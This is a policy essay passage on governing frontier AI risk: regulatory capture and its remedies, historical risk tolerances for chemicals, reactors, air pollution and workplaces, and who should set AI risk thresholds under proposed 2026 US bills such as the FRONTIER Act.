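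The most convincing evidence of a company's sincerity would be support for a rule that burdened it more than its rivals, or continued support for a rule after its commercial position had changed. Anthropic's $40 million donation proves little, because a sincere company and a self-interested one could both have made it. Lawmakers can judge a bill without knowing a company's motives. They can estimate how much danger a rule would prevent and whom it would burden, and have someone other than the companies check the estimates.

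### The opposite failure

A regulator may also block too much even without industry influence, because the public blames it more for accidents than for delays. If it blocks a model that would have helped researchers find a new antibiotic, the patients who die without that drug will probably never hear of the model.

The evidence from drugs is more mixed than this argument suggests. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat (2019) asked how much risk of approving an ineffective drug the FDA should accept, given the harm that each disease causes. The usual standard allows a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. They calculated that the best figure was about 24% to 28% for pancreatic cancer, but only 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. On those estimates, the FDA is far too strict about drugs for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lenient about drugs for prostate cancer.

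An AI regulator would also face loud complaints when it refused a model, because the developer would have lobbyists and millions of customers might be waiting for the product. Industry pressure could even correct an agency that was too cautious. Carpenter and Moss would not call that capture, because policy would be moving towards the public interest. But this pressure works best for products that already have a rich company behind them, and a small developer that never started because it expected a refusal would have no lobbyists.

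Other groups might want the regulator to refuse. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out that AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, teachers, doctors and many other professionals, who could try to influence a central regulator. The 2026 bills make this harder by limiting the regulator's main powers to catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills 50 people. A medical association, for example, would struggle to show that a chatbot's diagnoses pose a risk of that kind.

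Congress could require the regulator to estimate and publish the benefits lost when it refuses to approve a model. The regulator should also review old refusals. If a foreign company released a similar model and no harm followed for two years, the original decision might have been too strict, though a rare danger could take longer to appear.

### Which remedies would work

Federal law already bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances. Someone who joined an AI regulator from OpenAI would usually have to sell any shares in the company or stay out of decisions about it. One expert told Wei and colleagues that government ethics offices often don't know enough about AI companies to apply such rules well. Training their staff would be cheap. Banning everyone who had ever worked for a leading developer would also prevent these conflicts of interest, but the agency would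 lose much of the expertise that justifies it.

Cooling-off periods make officials wait before joining a company they regulated. A senior bank examiner, for instance, generally has to wait a year before working for a bank they examined. A year is a long time in AI, and a specialist who had to stay out of the industry for that long might never join the government. A narrow ban on joining a company whose models the official had personally tested would do less harm to recruitment, especially if the government paid the official during the wait.

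Testers employed by the regulator, as in the SAFE AI Act, would not depend on a developer for their next contract, but they might come to identify with the company staff they worked beside every day. For this reason, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its resident inspectors can stay at one power plant. An AI regulator could also rotate its testers, although new ones would need time to learn each company's systems. If private verifiers did the testing, even a small government team that repeated some of their tests would make it riskier for them to be lenient.

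The best evidence on verifiers comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) worked with the state regulator on a trial of 473 plants. In one group, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. The remaining plants kept the old system.

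Under the old system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Auditors in the reformed group were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant had met the limit, and plants in that group cut their pollution. Because the reforms took effect together, the experiment can't show how much random assignment achieved alone. Measuring smoke a second time is also easier than repeating a judgment about a model's dangers.

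Still, the result is a strong reason to change the July FRONTIER Act, under which very large developers would hire their own IVOs. The Under Secretary could instead collect the money from developers and assign the IVOs by lottery. The lottery would stop a friendly official from giving a favoured company an easy verifier, and an IVO would no longer lose business by offending a developer.

A publicly funded advocate could deal with the shortage of outside voices in rulemaking. Many American states pay an office to represent customers when an electricity company wants to raise its prices. A similar office for AI could hire experts, answer the companies' comments and, if Congress allowed it, sue when the regulator ignored a danger. But electricity customers mostly want lower bills, while the public wants AI models to be both safe and useful, so Congress would have to tell the advocate whether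 to argue only for safety or also against unnecessary refusals. Arguing only for safety seems better, because the companies already have a strong incentive to argue against refusals.

According to Lori Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act's yearly report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) would cover the state of the IVO market, the IVOs' independence from the AI industry and how to preserve that independence. The GAO could look for the kind of evidence that Carpenter and Moss want, such as IVOs that lost work after writing critical reports or softened their findings after a developer complained. There would be too few companies for useful statistics, so the GAO could learn more by asking two IVOs to assess the same model separately and comparing their reports, but Congress would have to require the developer to cooperate. The GAO can't punish a lenient IVO, so its report would matter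 only if Congress or the Under Secretary acted on it.

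## Who set the acceptable risk for chemicals, reactors and air pollution?

Even a regulator that resisted capture would need a risk tolerance to enforce, such as the limit of two in the virus trial. Congress, agencies and courts have each set risk tolerances for older dangers, and some have lasted much better than others.

### Congress chooses zero

In 1958 Congress passed a law on food additives that included the Delaney Clause, named after James Delaney, a New York congressman who had led a two-year investigation of chemicals in food. Under the clause, quoted in Cooper's *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks*, an additive is not safe if "it is found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal". Congress later wrote similar clauses for colourings and animal drugs. Officials could not consider how small the risk was or what good the substance did.

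The zero-risk rule became stricter every few years after 1958, without anyone voting for it, because testing improved. In 1958, scientists had tested few chemicals for cancer, and laboratories typically measured traces in parts per million. By the 1980s, laboratories could often find a few parts per billion, so a pesticide residue that earlier chemists would have missed was now illegal, although the food had not changed. Tests that fed rats and mice very large doses were also finding many more carcinogens.

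Congress soon made an exception for saccharin, a popular sweetener and at the time the only artificial one on the American market. In 1977 the FDA moved to ban it because it caused bladder tumours in rats. Within months Congress suspended the ban and required a warning label instead. It kept renewing the suspension, and dropped the label requirement in 2000.

Officials looked for a way around the clause too. Cooper says the FDA grew more confident that it could calculate cancer risks and make acceptable decisions from the results. In 1986 it approved the dye Orange No. 17 for cosmetics after estimating a lifetime cancer risk of at most one in 19 billion. The consumer group Public Citizen sued, and a federal appeals court ruled that the clause had no exception for trivial risks.

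Pesticides caused the most trouble. *New Uniform Standards for Pesticide Residues in Food* (Mintzer and Osteen, 1997) explains that the clause applied to residues in processed food, while for raw crops the EPA could also consider the need for an adequate and economical food supply. Drying grapes concentrates the residue, so raisins could be illegal even if the grapes had been sprayed legally. In 1988 the EPA tried to solve this by ignoring risks below about one in a million, but in 1992 another appeals court held that the clause allowed no risk at all. The case concerned four pesticides, according to LexPlug's *Les v. Reilly*.

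Congress took four more years to act, and by then a legal settlement was forcing the EPA to reconsider dozens of pesticides. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 removed pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause and required "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from them, on both raw and processed food. The statute did not define this standard numerically, but a House committee report, which is not law, explained that for most carcinogens it meant a lifetime risk below about one in a million. *Food Quality Protection Act limits Delaney Clause* (MacArthur, 1996) reported that both houses passed the act unanimously, so disagreement over the final text can hardly explain the delay.

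The clause still covers additives and colourings. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of the food dye Red No. 3 because high doses gave male rats cancer, though it said the dye does not cause cancer in humans the way it does in rats. A rule this rigid can produce odd results, but officials cannot relax it to favour a company, and consumer groups could enforce it in court because judges had nothing to interpret.

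### Congress sets a trigger

Congress took a less rigid approach to toxic air pollution. The Clean Air Act of 1970 had told the EPA to limit hazardous pollutants with an "ample margin of safety". If a pollutant can cause cancer at any dose, that phrase seems to require closing every factory that emits it. The EPA mostly avoided the problem by rarely setting standards, covering only seven pollutants in 20 years.

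In 1990 Congress listed 189 pollutants and told the EPA to regulate them in two stages. The agency would first require each kind of factory to match the emissions of the cleanest existing plants. Eight years later it would assess the remaining risk. If the person most exposed to a factory's emissions still faced a lifetime cancer risk of at least one in a million, the EPA had to issue a further standard.

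If a chemical plant leaves its nearest neighbour with a risk of 40 in a million, the statute forces the EPA to act but doesn't say how far it must reduce the risk. In a 1989 rule on benzene, the agency had treated a risk of up to about 100 in a million as normally acceptable, and Congress preserved that approach in the 1990 law. The EPA can therefore decide, after considering the costs, that 40 in a million is low enough. Environmental groups argued that the agency had to reduce such risks to one in a million, but an appeals court disagreed in 2008 and let it keep a standard that left some people with a risk of 100 in a million.

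The famous number in the statute is therefore a hundred times stricter than the one the EPA set, which is usually used to limit what a factory may emit. This arrangement has worked better than the Delaney Clause in one respect, since the EPA can respond to new evidence without asking Congress. But a citizen who read only the statute could easily think the government accepts much less risk than it does.

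### Congress writes the words and the agency picks the number

Congress left it to the EPA to choose the numbers for common air pollutants such as ozone and soot. The Clean Air Act requires the agency to set national limits that are "requisite to protect the public health", with an adequate margin of safety. In 1997 the EPA tightened the ozone limit and set its first limits for very fine particles, including an annual average of 15 micrograms per cubic metre.

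Scientists knew of no level at which either pollutant became harmless. The EPA had to set its limits somewhere above zero, and an appeals court complained that the agency had no principle for deciding where. The court thought the statute might unconstitutionally grant legislative power to the EPA unless the agency adopted a clearer principle of its own.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001). Justice Antonin Scalia thought an agency could not cure an excessive grant of power by choosing its own limits, because choosing them would itself exercise that power. But he found no excessive grant in this case, because "requisite" meant sufficient but no more than necessary, which satisfied the intelligible-principle test. Congress did not have to say how much harm was too much. Ballotpedia's *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* records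 no dissents.

The Court also held that the EPA may not consider costs when it sets these limits. Scalia noted that Congress had expressly mentioned costs in other parts of the act, and he would not read such an important power into vague words like "adequate margin". This rule is hard to apply to a pollutant with no safe level, because cost is the most obvious reason to set a limit above zero. Justice Stephen Breyer tried to address this problem in a separate opinion, arguing that the EPA need not remove every risk and could consider how much risk people ordinarily tolerate. Under that approach, the agency would have to judge public values as part of its decision about public health.

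The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review its air pollution limits every five years, with advice from a committee of outside scientists, though the agency has often been late. The EPA lowered the annual limit for fine particles to 12 micrograms per cubic meter in 2012 and to 9 in 2024. In November 2025, under a new president, it asked a court to strike down the 2024 limit.

The White House has also brought costs back into these decisions. In 2011 President Obama told the EPA to withdraw a stricter ozone limit that it had nearly finished, citing regulatory burdens and the weak economy. He could give those reasons for postponing a limit even though the EPA could not lawfully have given them for choosing one.

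### The nuclear regulator chooses for itself

Congress gave even less guidance on nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires "adequate protection" of public health and safety but does not define that phrase. For two decades regulators had no way to calculate a reactor's overall risk, so they relied on cautious design rules. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in August 2025, nobody directly addressed how safe was safe enough.

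That changed after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The next year, the commission's advisory committee of reactor experts proposed trial numerical criteria. These included spending up to $5 million to prevent one early death, and a rule that counted one large disaster as worse than many small accidents with the same total deaths. The committee accepted that choosing them was a "predominantly social and political task".

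The commission then held two workshops in 1981 with industry, universities and public interest groups, and published a draft for comment in 1982. It tried out a revised version for two years and adopted the final policy in August 1986. The policy states that nuclear power should add no significant risk to the life and health of people living nearby, and uses two limits to define this:

- The average person within a mile of a plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident no greater than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents.
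- People within 10 miles should face a risk of fatal cancer from the plant no greater than 0.1% of their cancer risk from all other causes.

About 2 in every 1,000 Americans die of cancer each year, so the second limit allows roughly 2 deaths a year per million people. The limit for accidents allows about one death a year per 2 million people. Many commenters from industry had wanted 1%, which would have allowed ten times as much risk. The commission kept 0.1% because it judged that people near a plant would then have no special reason to worry.

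Other choices are less visible. The commission's draft had averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles of a plant. Changing this to 10 miles made the limit stricter, because people further away would have lowered the average. But the limit does not depend on how many people live within 10 miles, so it would allow an average of two cancer deaths a year around a plant with a million neighbours, and only one every 100 years around a plant with 5,000.

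The policy also sets no limit on land contamination. At Fukushima in 2011, radiation killed few if any people, but more than 100,000 had to leave their homes. The commission's advisory committee then supported exploring broader changes, which could have included a policy on property damage. The commissioners instead followed their staff's recommendation to update the guidance on costs and benefits.

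The safety goals have little legal force. The commission decided in 1990 that risk estimates were too uncertain for the goals to serve as licensing standards, and told its staff to use them to judge regulations, not individual plants. The goals matter most when the NRC considers ordering improvements to existing reactors. Travers (2001), in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, told the commissioners that the policy statement containing the goals "was not a regulation" but had influenced how the agency decided on such orders. The staff first check whether an improvement would make serious core damage much less likely, using a benchmark of one such accident per 10,000 years of operation. They then check whether the improvement is worth its cost.

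Travers, who led the staff, recommended an updated statement that year. The commissioners rejected it, and the text has not changed since 1986. The NRC has also avoided relying on a single number in newer rules. In response to comments on a licensing rule for advanced reactors, the NRC (2026) wrote that no single requirement governs whether a plant is "safe enough".

The process was unusually open for an agency acting without instructions from Congress. It may have changed less than the effort suggests, since the risk studies the commission reviewed in 1990 indicated that those plants already did better than the goals. A resident who thought 0.1% was too high had almost no way to challenge the figure, because courts have little to review in a policy statement that binds nobody.

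### A court demands a significant risk

Judges came closest to choosing a risk tolerance in a dispute about benzene, a chemical in petrol that can cause leukaemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires the Labor Secretary to protect workers' health "to the extent feasible" by setting limits for toxic substances. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It did not estimate how many lives this would save. Its policy was to assume that no exposure to a carcinogen is safe and to choose the lowest level industry could afford.

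In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit by 5 votes to 4, with no majority opinion. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the largest group on the winning side, relied on the act's definition of standards as necessary for "safe or healthful employment". He reasoned that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", so the Secretary must first find that workers face a significant risk.

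Stevens wrote that if chlorinated water had a one in a billion chance of giving someone fatal cancer, the risk plainly would not be significant. If regularly breathing petrol vapour had a one in a thousand chance of killing someone, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. He said the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket" and left the agency to choose a figure between the two. OSHA has since used one in a thousand, over a working life of 45 years, as its usual guide to what is clearly significant. The closest thing American workers have to a national risk limit therefore came from an example in a judge's opinion, without a vote in Congress or an agency first proposing it for public comment.

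Justice William Rehnquist supplied the fifth vote for a different reason. He thought the phrase "to the extent feasible" gave the Secretary no guidance on how to balance lives against money, and that Congress had used it because its members could not agree. He would have struck down that part of the statute, writing that elected representatives must make "the hard choices, and not the filling in of the blanks". No other Justice joined him. Two decades later, in *Whitman*, he joined Scalia's opinion upholding a statute that was about as vague.

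The four dissenters objected that the significant-risk requirement appeared nowhere in the act. They had a good point, because Stevens had built it from a general definition, and the section on toxic substances seems to require more protection. The U.S. Supreme Court followed the text more closely in 1981, when it upheld OSHA's limits on cotton dust. It ruled that "feasible" means capable of being done, so the agency did not have to show that the benefits exceeded the costs. Congress had already balanced them by putting workers' health first.

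In 1987 OSHA produced the evidence on benzene that the Court had asked for. It estimated that 45 years of exposure at the old limit would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, and that a limit of 1 part per million would reduce this to about 10. It then adopted the 1 part per million limit, which the Court had earlier rejected. William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan estimated in 1989 that the delay would eventually cause between 30 and 490 deaths.

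The episode supports the Court's view that an agency should try to measure a danger before regulating it, since the estimate turned out to justify the rule. But it also shows that requiring an estimate first can leave people breathing the chemical while the agency produces one. Even the new limit left a risk ten times greater than Stevens's example, because OSHA did not think industry could feasibly go lower.

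### Britain publishes its limits

The British regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has been more explicit. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the long public inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station at Sizewell, recommended that HSE publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. HSE published a document setting out these levels for nuclear power in 1988, revised it after public comment, and extended the approach to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

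The HSE treats a one in 1,000 chance of death each year as roughly the most that any substantial group of workers should face. For members of the public who have a risk imposed on them, the limit is one in 10,000 a year. When the risk is below about one in a million a year, the HSE generally asks for no further reduction. It also suggested that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if such an accident is expected more than once in 5,000 years.

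An employer must reduce a risk that falls between the upper and lower levels as far as is "reasonably practicable". A court held in 1949 that this means taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose 100 workers each face a one in 20,000 chance of death a year, and a guard on a machine would halve that chance. The guard would prevent one death every 400 years, which is worth £2,500 a year if preventing a death is worth £1 million. The employer would probably have to buy a guard that cost £3,000 a year, but not one that cost £100,000.

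American nuclear rules contain a similar duty to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". In July 2026 the NRC proposed removing those words while keeping its fixed dose limits, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). Without a duty like this, a company that barely meets a limit has no legal reason to do better.

Like the NRC, the HSE set its numerical limits as guidelines, without a vote in the legislature. But Parliament had enacted the duty to do what is reasonably practicable, and judges can enforce it. The limits are also public, so anyone can see that the HSE accepts ten times as much risk for workers, who are paid and have some choice, as for the public.

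The figures are hard to compare because some cover a year and others a lifetime. Spread over 70 years, the Clean Air Act's one in a million is about one in 70 million a year. OSHA's one in a thousand over a working life is about one in 45,000 a year, and the NRC's cancer limit is one in 500,000 a year. Britain's upper limit for workers is about 70,000 times the Clean Air Act's trigger, but the British limit is the most risk the regulator will tolerate, while the Clean Air Act's trigger only requires the regulator to review the risk again.

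| Rule | Who chose | Number or words | How it changes | Who could challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney Clause | Congress | No additive that causes cancer | Act of Congress, as for pesticides in 1996 | Companies and consumer groups, over how agencies apply it |
| Toxic air pollutants | Congress set the trigger; the EPA sets the final level | Trigger: lifetime risk of one in a million. Normally acceptable: up to about 100 in a million | Act of Congress for the trigger; EPA rule for the level | Companies and environmental groups |
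| Air quality limits | Congress wrote the words; the EPA sets the number | "Requisite to protect the public health"; 9 micrograms of fine particles in the 2024 rule | EPA review, due every five years | Companies, states and environmental groups |
| Reactor safety goals | NRC | 0.1% of the risk from other accidents or other causes of cancer | Vote of the commissioners; no change since 1986 | Almost nobody |
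| Workplace chemicals | Congress wrote the words; the Supreme Court added a threshold; OSHA sets each limit | "Significant risk"; OSHA's guide is one in a thousand over a working life | OSHA rule for each chemical; Act of Congress or new ruling for the threshold | Employers and unions |
| British tolerability limits | HSE | One in 1,000 a year for workers; one in 10,000 for the public | New HSE guidance | Employers, by arguing in court that they did all that was reasonably practicable |

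## Should a legislature or an expert agency set the risk tolerance for AI?

Among the bodies that set those older limits, only Congress answers directly to voters, and its strictest limit, the Delaney Clause, caused the most trouble. That record is evidence about who sets limits well, but the case for a legislature rests mostly on who has the right to set them.

### The case for the legislature

Suppose a new model would bring $100 billion of benefits, mostly to its developer and customers, and would add a small chance of an epidemic. The epidemic could kill a farmer in Nebraska who has never used AI. Whoever sets the risk tolerance decides whether the farmer should bear that risk for other people's gain. The engineer who built the model can estimate the risk far better than the farmer can, but that doesn't give the engineer the right to accept it on the farmer's behalf.

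In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), the political scientist Robert Dahl argued that specialists knew more than the public about warheads and missiles, but that nuclear strategy also depended on moral judgments and on how much risk to run. He saw no reason to think specialists were better at deciding those questions. AI specialists may also have unusual attitudes to the risks of AI, because people who choose a career in AI probably expect more good from it than most voters do, and many own shares in AI companies.

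Congress may not represent the public's attitude to risk well, but American voters who dislike the risk limit it sets can at least replace the members who voted for it. Few voters have a view on whether a 1 in 10,000 chance of an epidemic is acceptable, and they don't choose senators on that basis. The people at risk may also include farmers in Kenya, who have no vote in American elections, but an agency has no better claim to speak for them.

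### The case for the agency

Supporters of an agency can accept that risk tolerance is a value judgment and still argue that it can't be separated from the technical work. The philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out in 1953 that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide how much is enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. In the virus trial, the agency's staff must decide whether someone who gets nine steps out of ten right has succeeded. A biologist who worries more about epidemics than about delayed medicines has reason to say yes, which could raise the ratio from 1.8 to 2.2.

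In *Politics and Expertise* (2021), the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk finds values even earlier in the process, in the questions scientists choose to study and the assumptions they start from. Pamuk also describes a dilemma for scientific advisers, whose advice may be of little use to a politician if they keep to neutral facts, but who usually have to take a position on what matters to make it useful.

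If expert advice involves value judgments throughout, outsiders need to be able to inspect and contest it. Pamuk therefore wants advisers to publish their disagreements instead of negotiating a consensus, and does not conclude that experts should decide. Suppose three of an AI regulator's five advisers put the ratio at 1.8 and the other two, who count near misses as successes, put it at 2.2. A report that gave only the majority's figure would hide the value judgment that decided the case. The mixing of facts and values is thus a better argument for openness than for leaving the whole decision to an agency.

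Supporters of an agency also argue that numbers go out of date faster than Congress can replace them. This is true of tests such as the virus ratio. But the number of deaths people will accept for a given benefit changes much more slowly, and the NRC has kept its safety goals since 1986. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that limits stated as levels of risk are more durable because they leave companies free to change how they meet them.

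The argument that legislatures avoid painful choices has more support. Congress avoided one when it regulated toxic air pollutants, because its figure of one in a million only triggers a decision by the EPA. If Congress had to choose a number for AI or pass nothing, it might well pass nothing, and companies would keep choosing for themselves. But agencies avoid these choices too. The NRC's goals are not binding, and under the FRONTIER Act, an Under Secretary could leave the hardest judgments to IVOs.

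### Tucker's conditions for delegation

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, asks in *Unelected Power* (2018) when a democracy may hand a decision to officials whom politicians can't direct day to day. His main example is monetary policy. A government wants low inflation but may be tempted to cut interest rates before an election, so it sets the goal and lets a central bank choose the rate. Tucker turns this reasoning into conditions for delegation, and catastrophic AI risk meets only some of them.

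The legislature must be able to specify the goal. An inflation target of 2% is clear, and anyone can check it against the published figures every month. "Prevent unreasonable risk" is vague, and a numerical ceiling on the chance of a disaster would be much clearer, though nobody could check every month whether it was being met.

Society's preferences must also be reasonably stable. Nearly everyone wants to avoid an AI catastrophe, but people have not settled how much progress they would give up to do so. Between July and November 2026, the FRONTIER Act dropped its override of stronger state laws. If an agency had fixed a risk tolerance in July, it might no longer have matched Congress's by winter.

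Of the conditions for delegating a decision to an independent agency, AI best meets the one that politicians have trouble keeping their own promises. A president who had promised to enforce a safety limit would be tempted to waive it when it stopped an American model from matching a Chinese one, or when the developer was a friend. A finance minister who controls interest rates faces a similar temptation to cut them before an election.

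Tucker also requires tools that people can confidently expect to work, and a community of experts outside the agency who can criticize it. Gillian Hadfield's complaint that good enough tests don't exist yet is a serious problem for the first requirement. Outside experts exist, but they depend on AI companies for access to the models, so they would often struggle to tell whether the agency had made a mistake.

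An independent agency should not make major choices about society's values or about who gains and who loses. An agency that set the risk tolerance for AI would be making such a choice, but one that measured risk against a limit set by Congress could avoid doing so. Using the SAFE AI Act's power to limit how fast capabilities grow would involve such a choice even if Congress had set a limit on deaths, because slowing the industry would shift wealth and power between companies and perhaps between countries.

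Legislative committees must also be able to oversee the agency, which is doubtful while so few legislators understand frontier models. Finally, society must be able to reward officials with esteem for sticking to their goal. People can praise a central banker when prices are stable, but a regulator who prevents an epidemic by blocking a model may look like one who blocked a harmless model.

Tucker wrote these conditions for insulated agencies, and since *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress can hardly create one to regulate AI. An official whom the president can fire may have a better claim to make value judgments than an insulated one, because voters can punish the president for them. But voters can do so only if they know how much risk the official accepted, and the administration kept secret the standard it used to vet models in 2026. For an American regulator, the fifth condition is therefore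 mainly a reason for Congress or the president to state the risk tolerance in public.

### What a risk threshold is

In a paper written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung distinguish three kinds of limit. A compute threshold, such as 10²⁶ operations, is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, so they would use it only to pick out models for closer study. A capability threshold limits what a model can do, such as the ratio of two in the virus trial. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. Under American aviation guidance, for example, failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour.

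Risk thresholds let a regulator compare different dangers in the same units. If separate teams set capability thresholds for viruses and cyberattacks, they might accept ten times as many expected deaths from one as from the other without noticing. A risk threshold also fixes how much risk is acceptable before anyone sees the estimate for a particular model. Otherwise a company that has spent a billion dollars on a model can look at the estimate and then decide that it is acceptable.

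The main objection to a risk threshold is that nobody can estimate AI risks reliably. There are few past incidents, and companies know their models while governments have the intelligence on who might misuse them. A threshold also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest making this harder by asking separate assessors about each step of an attack, such as acquiring a biological weapon and releasing it. For now, they would let risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them. Companies would mostly rely on capability thresholds, set partly by working out what level of capability would exceed the acceptable risk.

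One argument for having regulators ultimately set the risk thresholds is that they have more legitimacy than companies and better incentives when the harm falls on other people. This is a convincing argument against leaving the choice to companies, but it is little help in choosing between a regulator and a legislature.

Other industries provide limited guidance. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their thresholds from other industries or countries, and few had systematically compared costs with benefits. The thresholds also differ widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, one survey they cite found that a British limit for transporting dangerous substances treated a yearly chance above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable, while a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels used 1 in a billion. Some of the gap may come from what each limit covers, but a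 factor of 100,000 is hard to explain by scientific disagreement.

### Who sets the thresholds now

AI companies mostly set their own risk tolerance. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 of them promised to define when severe risks would become intolerable. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it did not specify how likely such harm would have to be for the company to refuse the risk. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks companies to define their own risk tiers and justify the risks they accept.

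Deepika Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, recommended in 2025 that governments and companies adopt imperfect thresholds early and leave a wide margin of safety. That year, the physicist Max Tegmark urged companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligent system, a probability he called the Compton constant.

Arthur Compton, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, said in a 1959 interview that the scientists would have stopped if they had found more than about three chances in a million that a bomb would destroy the Earth. Other physicists later said they had ruled out the danger, so the figure may never have mattered much. With about 2.3 billion people alive at the time, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone comes to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. If Compton remembered correctly, a few scientists working in secret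 had set a risk tolerance for everyone on Earth.

The 2026 bills also contain numbers but leave out the probability of an incident. The FRONTIER Act uses figures of 50 deaths or injuries and $1 billion in damage to define how severe an incident must be, but describes its likelihood only as "foreseeable and material".

### What the FRONTIER Act would accept

The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives comes closest to setting a tolerance in its definition of acceptable mitigation, which requires a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with a 1% chance of causing 50,000 deaths has an expected toll of 500 deaths. American regulators often value preventing a death at about $13 million, so those deaths would be valued at $6.5 billion. If the model's anticipated benefits were $100 billion, it would pass. It would still pass if the chance were 15%, because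 the 7,500 expected deaths would be valued at $97.5 billion.

The definition compares total benefit with total risk, so it doesn't require a company to take cheap precautions. Suppose a $10 million safeguard would cut the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5%, preventing an expected 250 deaths, a benefit valued at $3.25 billion. A British employer in the same position would have to pay for the safeguard, because its cost is tiny compared with the benefit. The American developer's model already meets the definition without the safeguard, so its verifier would have no clear grounds to require it. Google's 2018 AI principles, which Koessler and colleagues quote, stated a stricter standard, promising to proceed only where benefits "substantially" outweighed risks.

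A test that counts benefits has an advantage over a fixed limit on risk, which could block a model that was likely to save far more people than it endangered. Congress could keep this advantage by requiring a model to pass the benefit test and stay below a maximum level of risk, with every reasonable precaution in place.

Under the July text, IVOs would have the main responsibility for applying the definition to the largest developers. Each of these developers would retain an IVO "of its choice", according to Policy Gradients, a blog of the Foundation for American Innovation. If the IVO recommends corrections, the developer would have 14 days to say what it will do about them, and the IVO would have another seven days to say whether that is enough.

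The Under Secretary can order a new assessment to check an IVO's findings, but never has to compare a particular model's benefits with its risks. Victims of a bad judgment could sue an IVO only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence.

Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill leaves the cost-benefit analysis to companies with a strong incentive to release risky models. The objection is largely right for developers below the top tier, because they need no IVO. For the largest companies, Fathom can reply that the bill "sets one public standard" and holds both the developer and its verifier to it. But under that same standard, one IVO might pass the model in the example because it counts all $100 billion of benefits, while another fails it because it counts only the $5 billion that last year's models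 could not have provided. The Under Secretary could reduce the problem by requiring every IVO to state which benefits it counts and what value it puts on a life.

The definition also affects whether and when the government learns of a danger. An IVO must refer a model to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours only if the model fails the benefit test in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The model in the example passes, so no rule would require an urgent warning about a 1% chance of 50,000 deaths. The danger should still appear in the IVO's regular report, but that could be months away. If the Secretary did learn of it, the test for using the emergency power is different and doesn't mention benefits. The Secretary could therefore halt a model that the IVO had correctly approved, and in practice the risk tolerance would depend on what the Secretary considered a "material" risk.

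### A limit borrowed from nuclear power

Congress could take a stricter approach based on the NRC's safety goals. The NRC's goal for accidents allows people near a reactor a yearly risk of death of about 5 in 10 million. If Congress applied that figure to AI and to all 340 million Americans, the limit would be 170 expected deaths a year. The yearly chance of an event that killed a million people could then be no more than about 1 in 5,900. The model with a 1% chance of causing 50,000 deaths would exceed the limit if the danger fell within one year, because 500 expected deaths is about three times the limit.

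The Dutch nuclear regulator sets a much stricter limit for large accidents. Koessler and colleagues report that it permits a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people, and that the permitted chance falls a hundredfold each time the death toll rises tenfold. The table extends that formula far beyond the accidents it was written for, and is based on the assumption that all of an AI model's risks and benefits fall within one year.

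| Deaths in one event | Highest chance under the July benefit test, with $100 billion of benefits | Highest yearly chance under the borrowed NRC figure | Highest yearly chance under the Dutch formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Certainty | 1 in 6 | 1 in a billion |
| 50,000 | 1 in 6.5 | 1 in 290 | 1 in 2.5 trillion |
| 1 million | 1 in 130 | 1 in 5,900 | 1 in a quadrillion |

A model that was certain to kill 1,000 people would pass the benefit test, since the deaths would be counted as a cost of only $13 billion. An IVO would surely refuse to approve such a model, but the definition would not give it a reason to refuse.

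The borrowed NRC figure looks far too lax for an event that kills 1,000 people, which shows a flaw in the analogy. The NRC wrote its goal for the few people who live within a mile of a reactor. Applying it to the whole country treats every American as if they lived that close. It also equates 170 deaths every year with a million deaths once in 5,900 years, although a million deaths at once could cause hospitals and governments to collapse.

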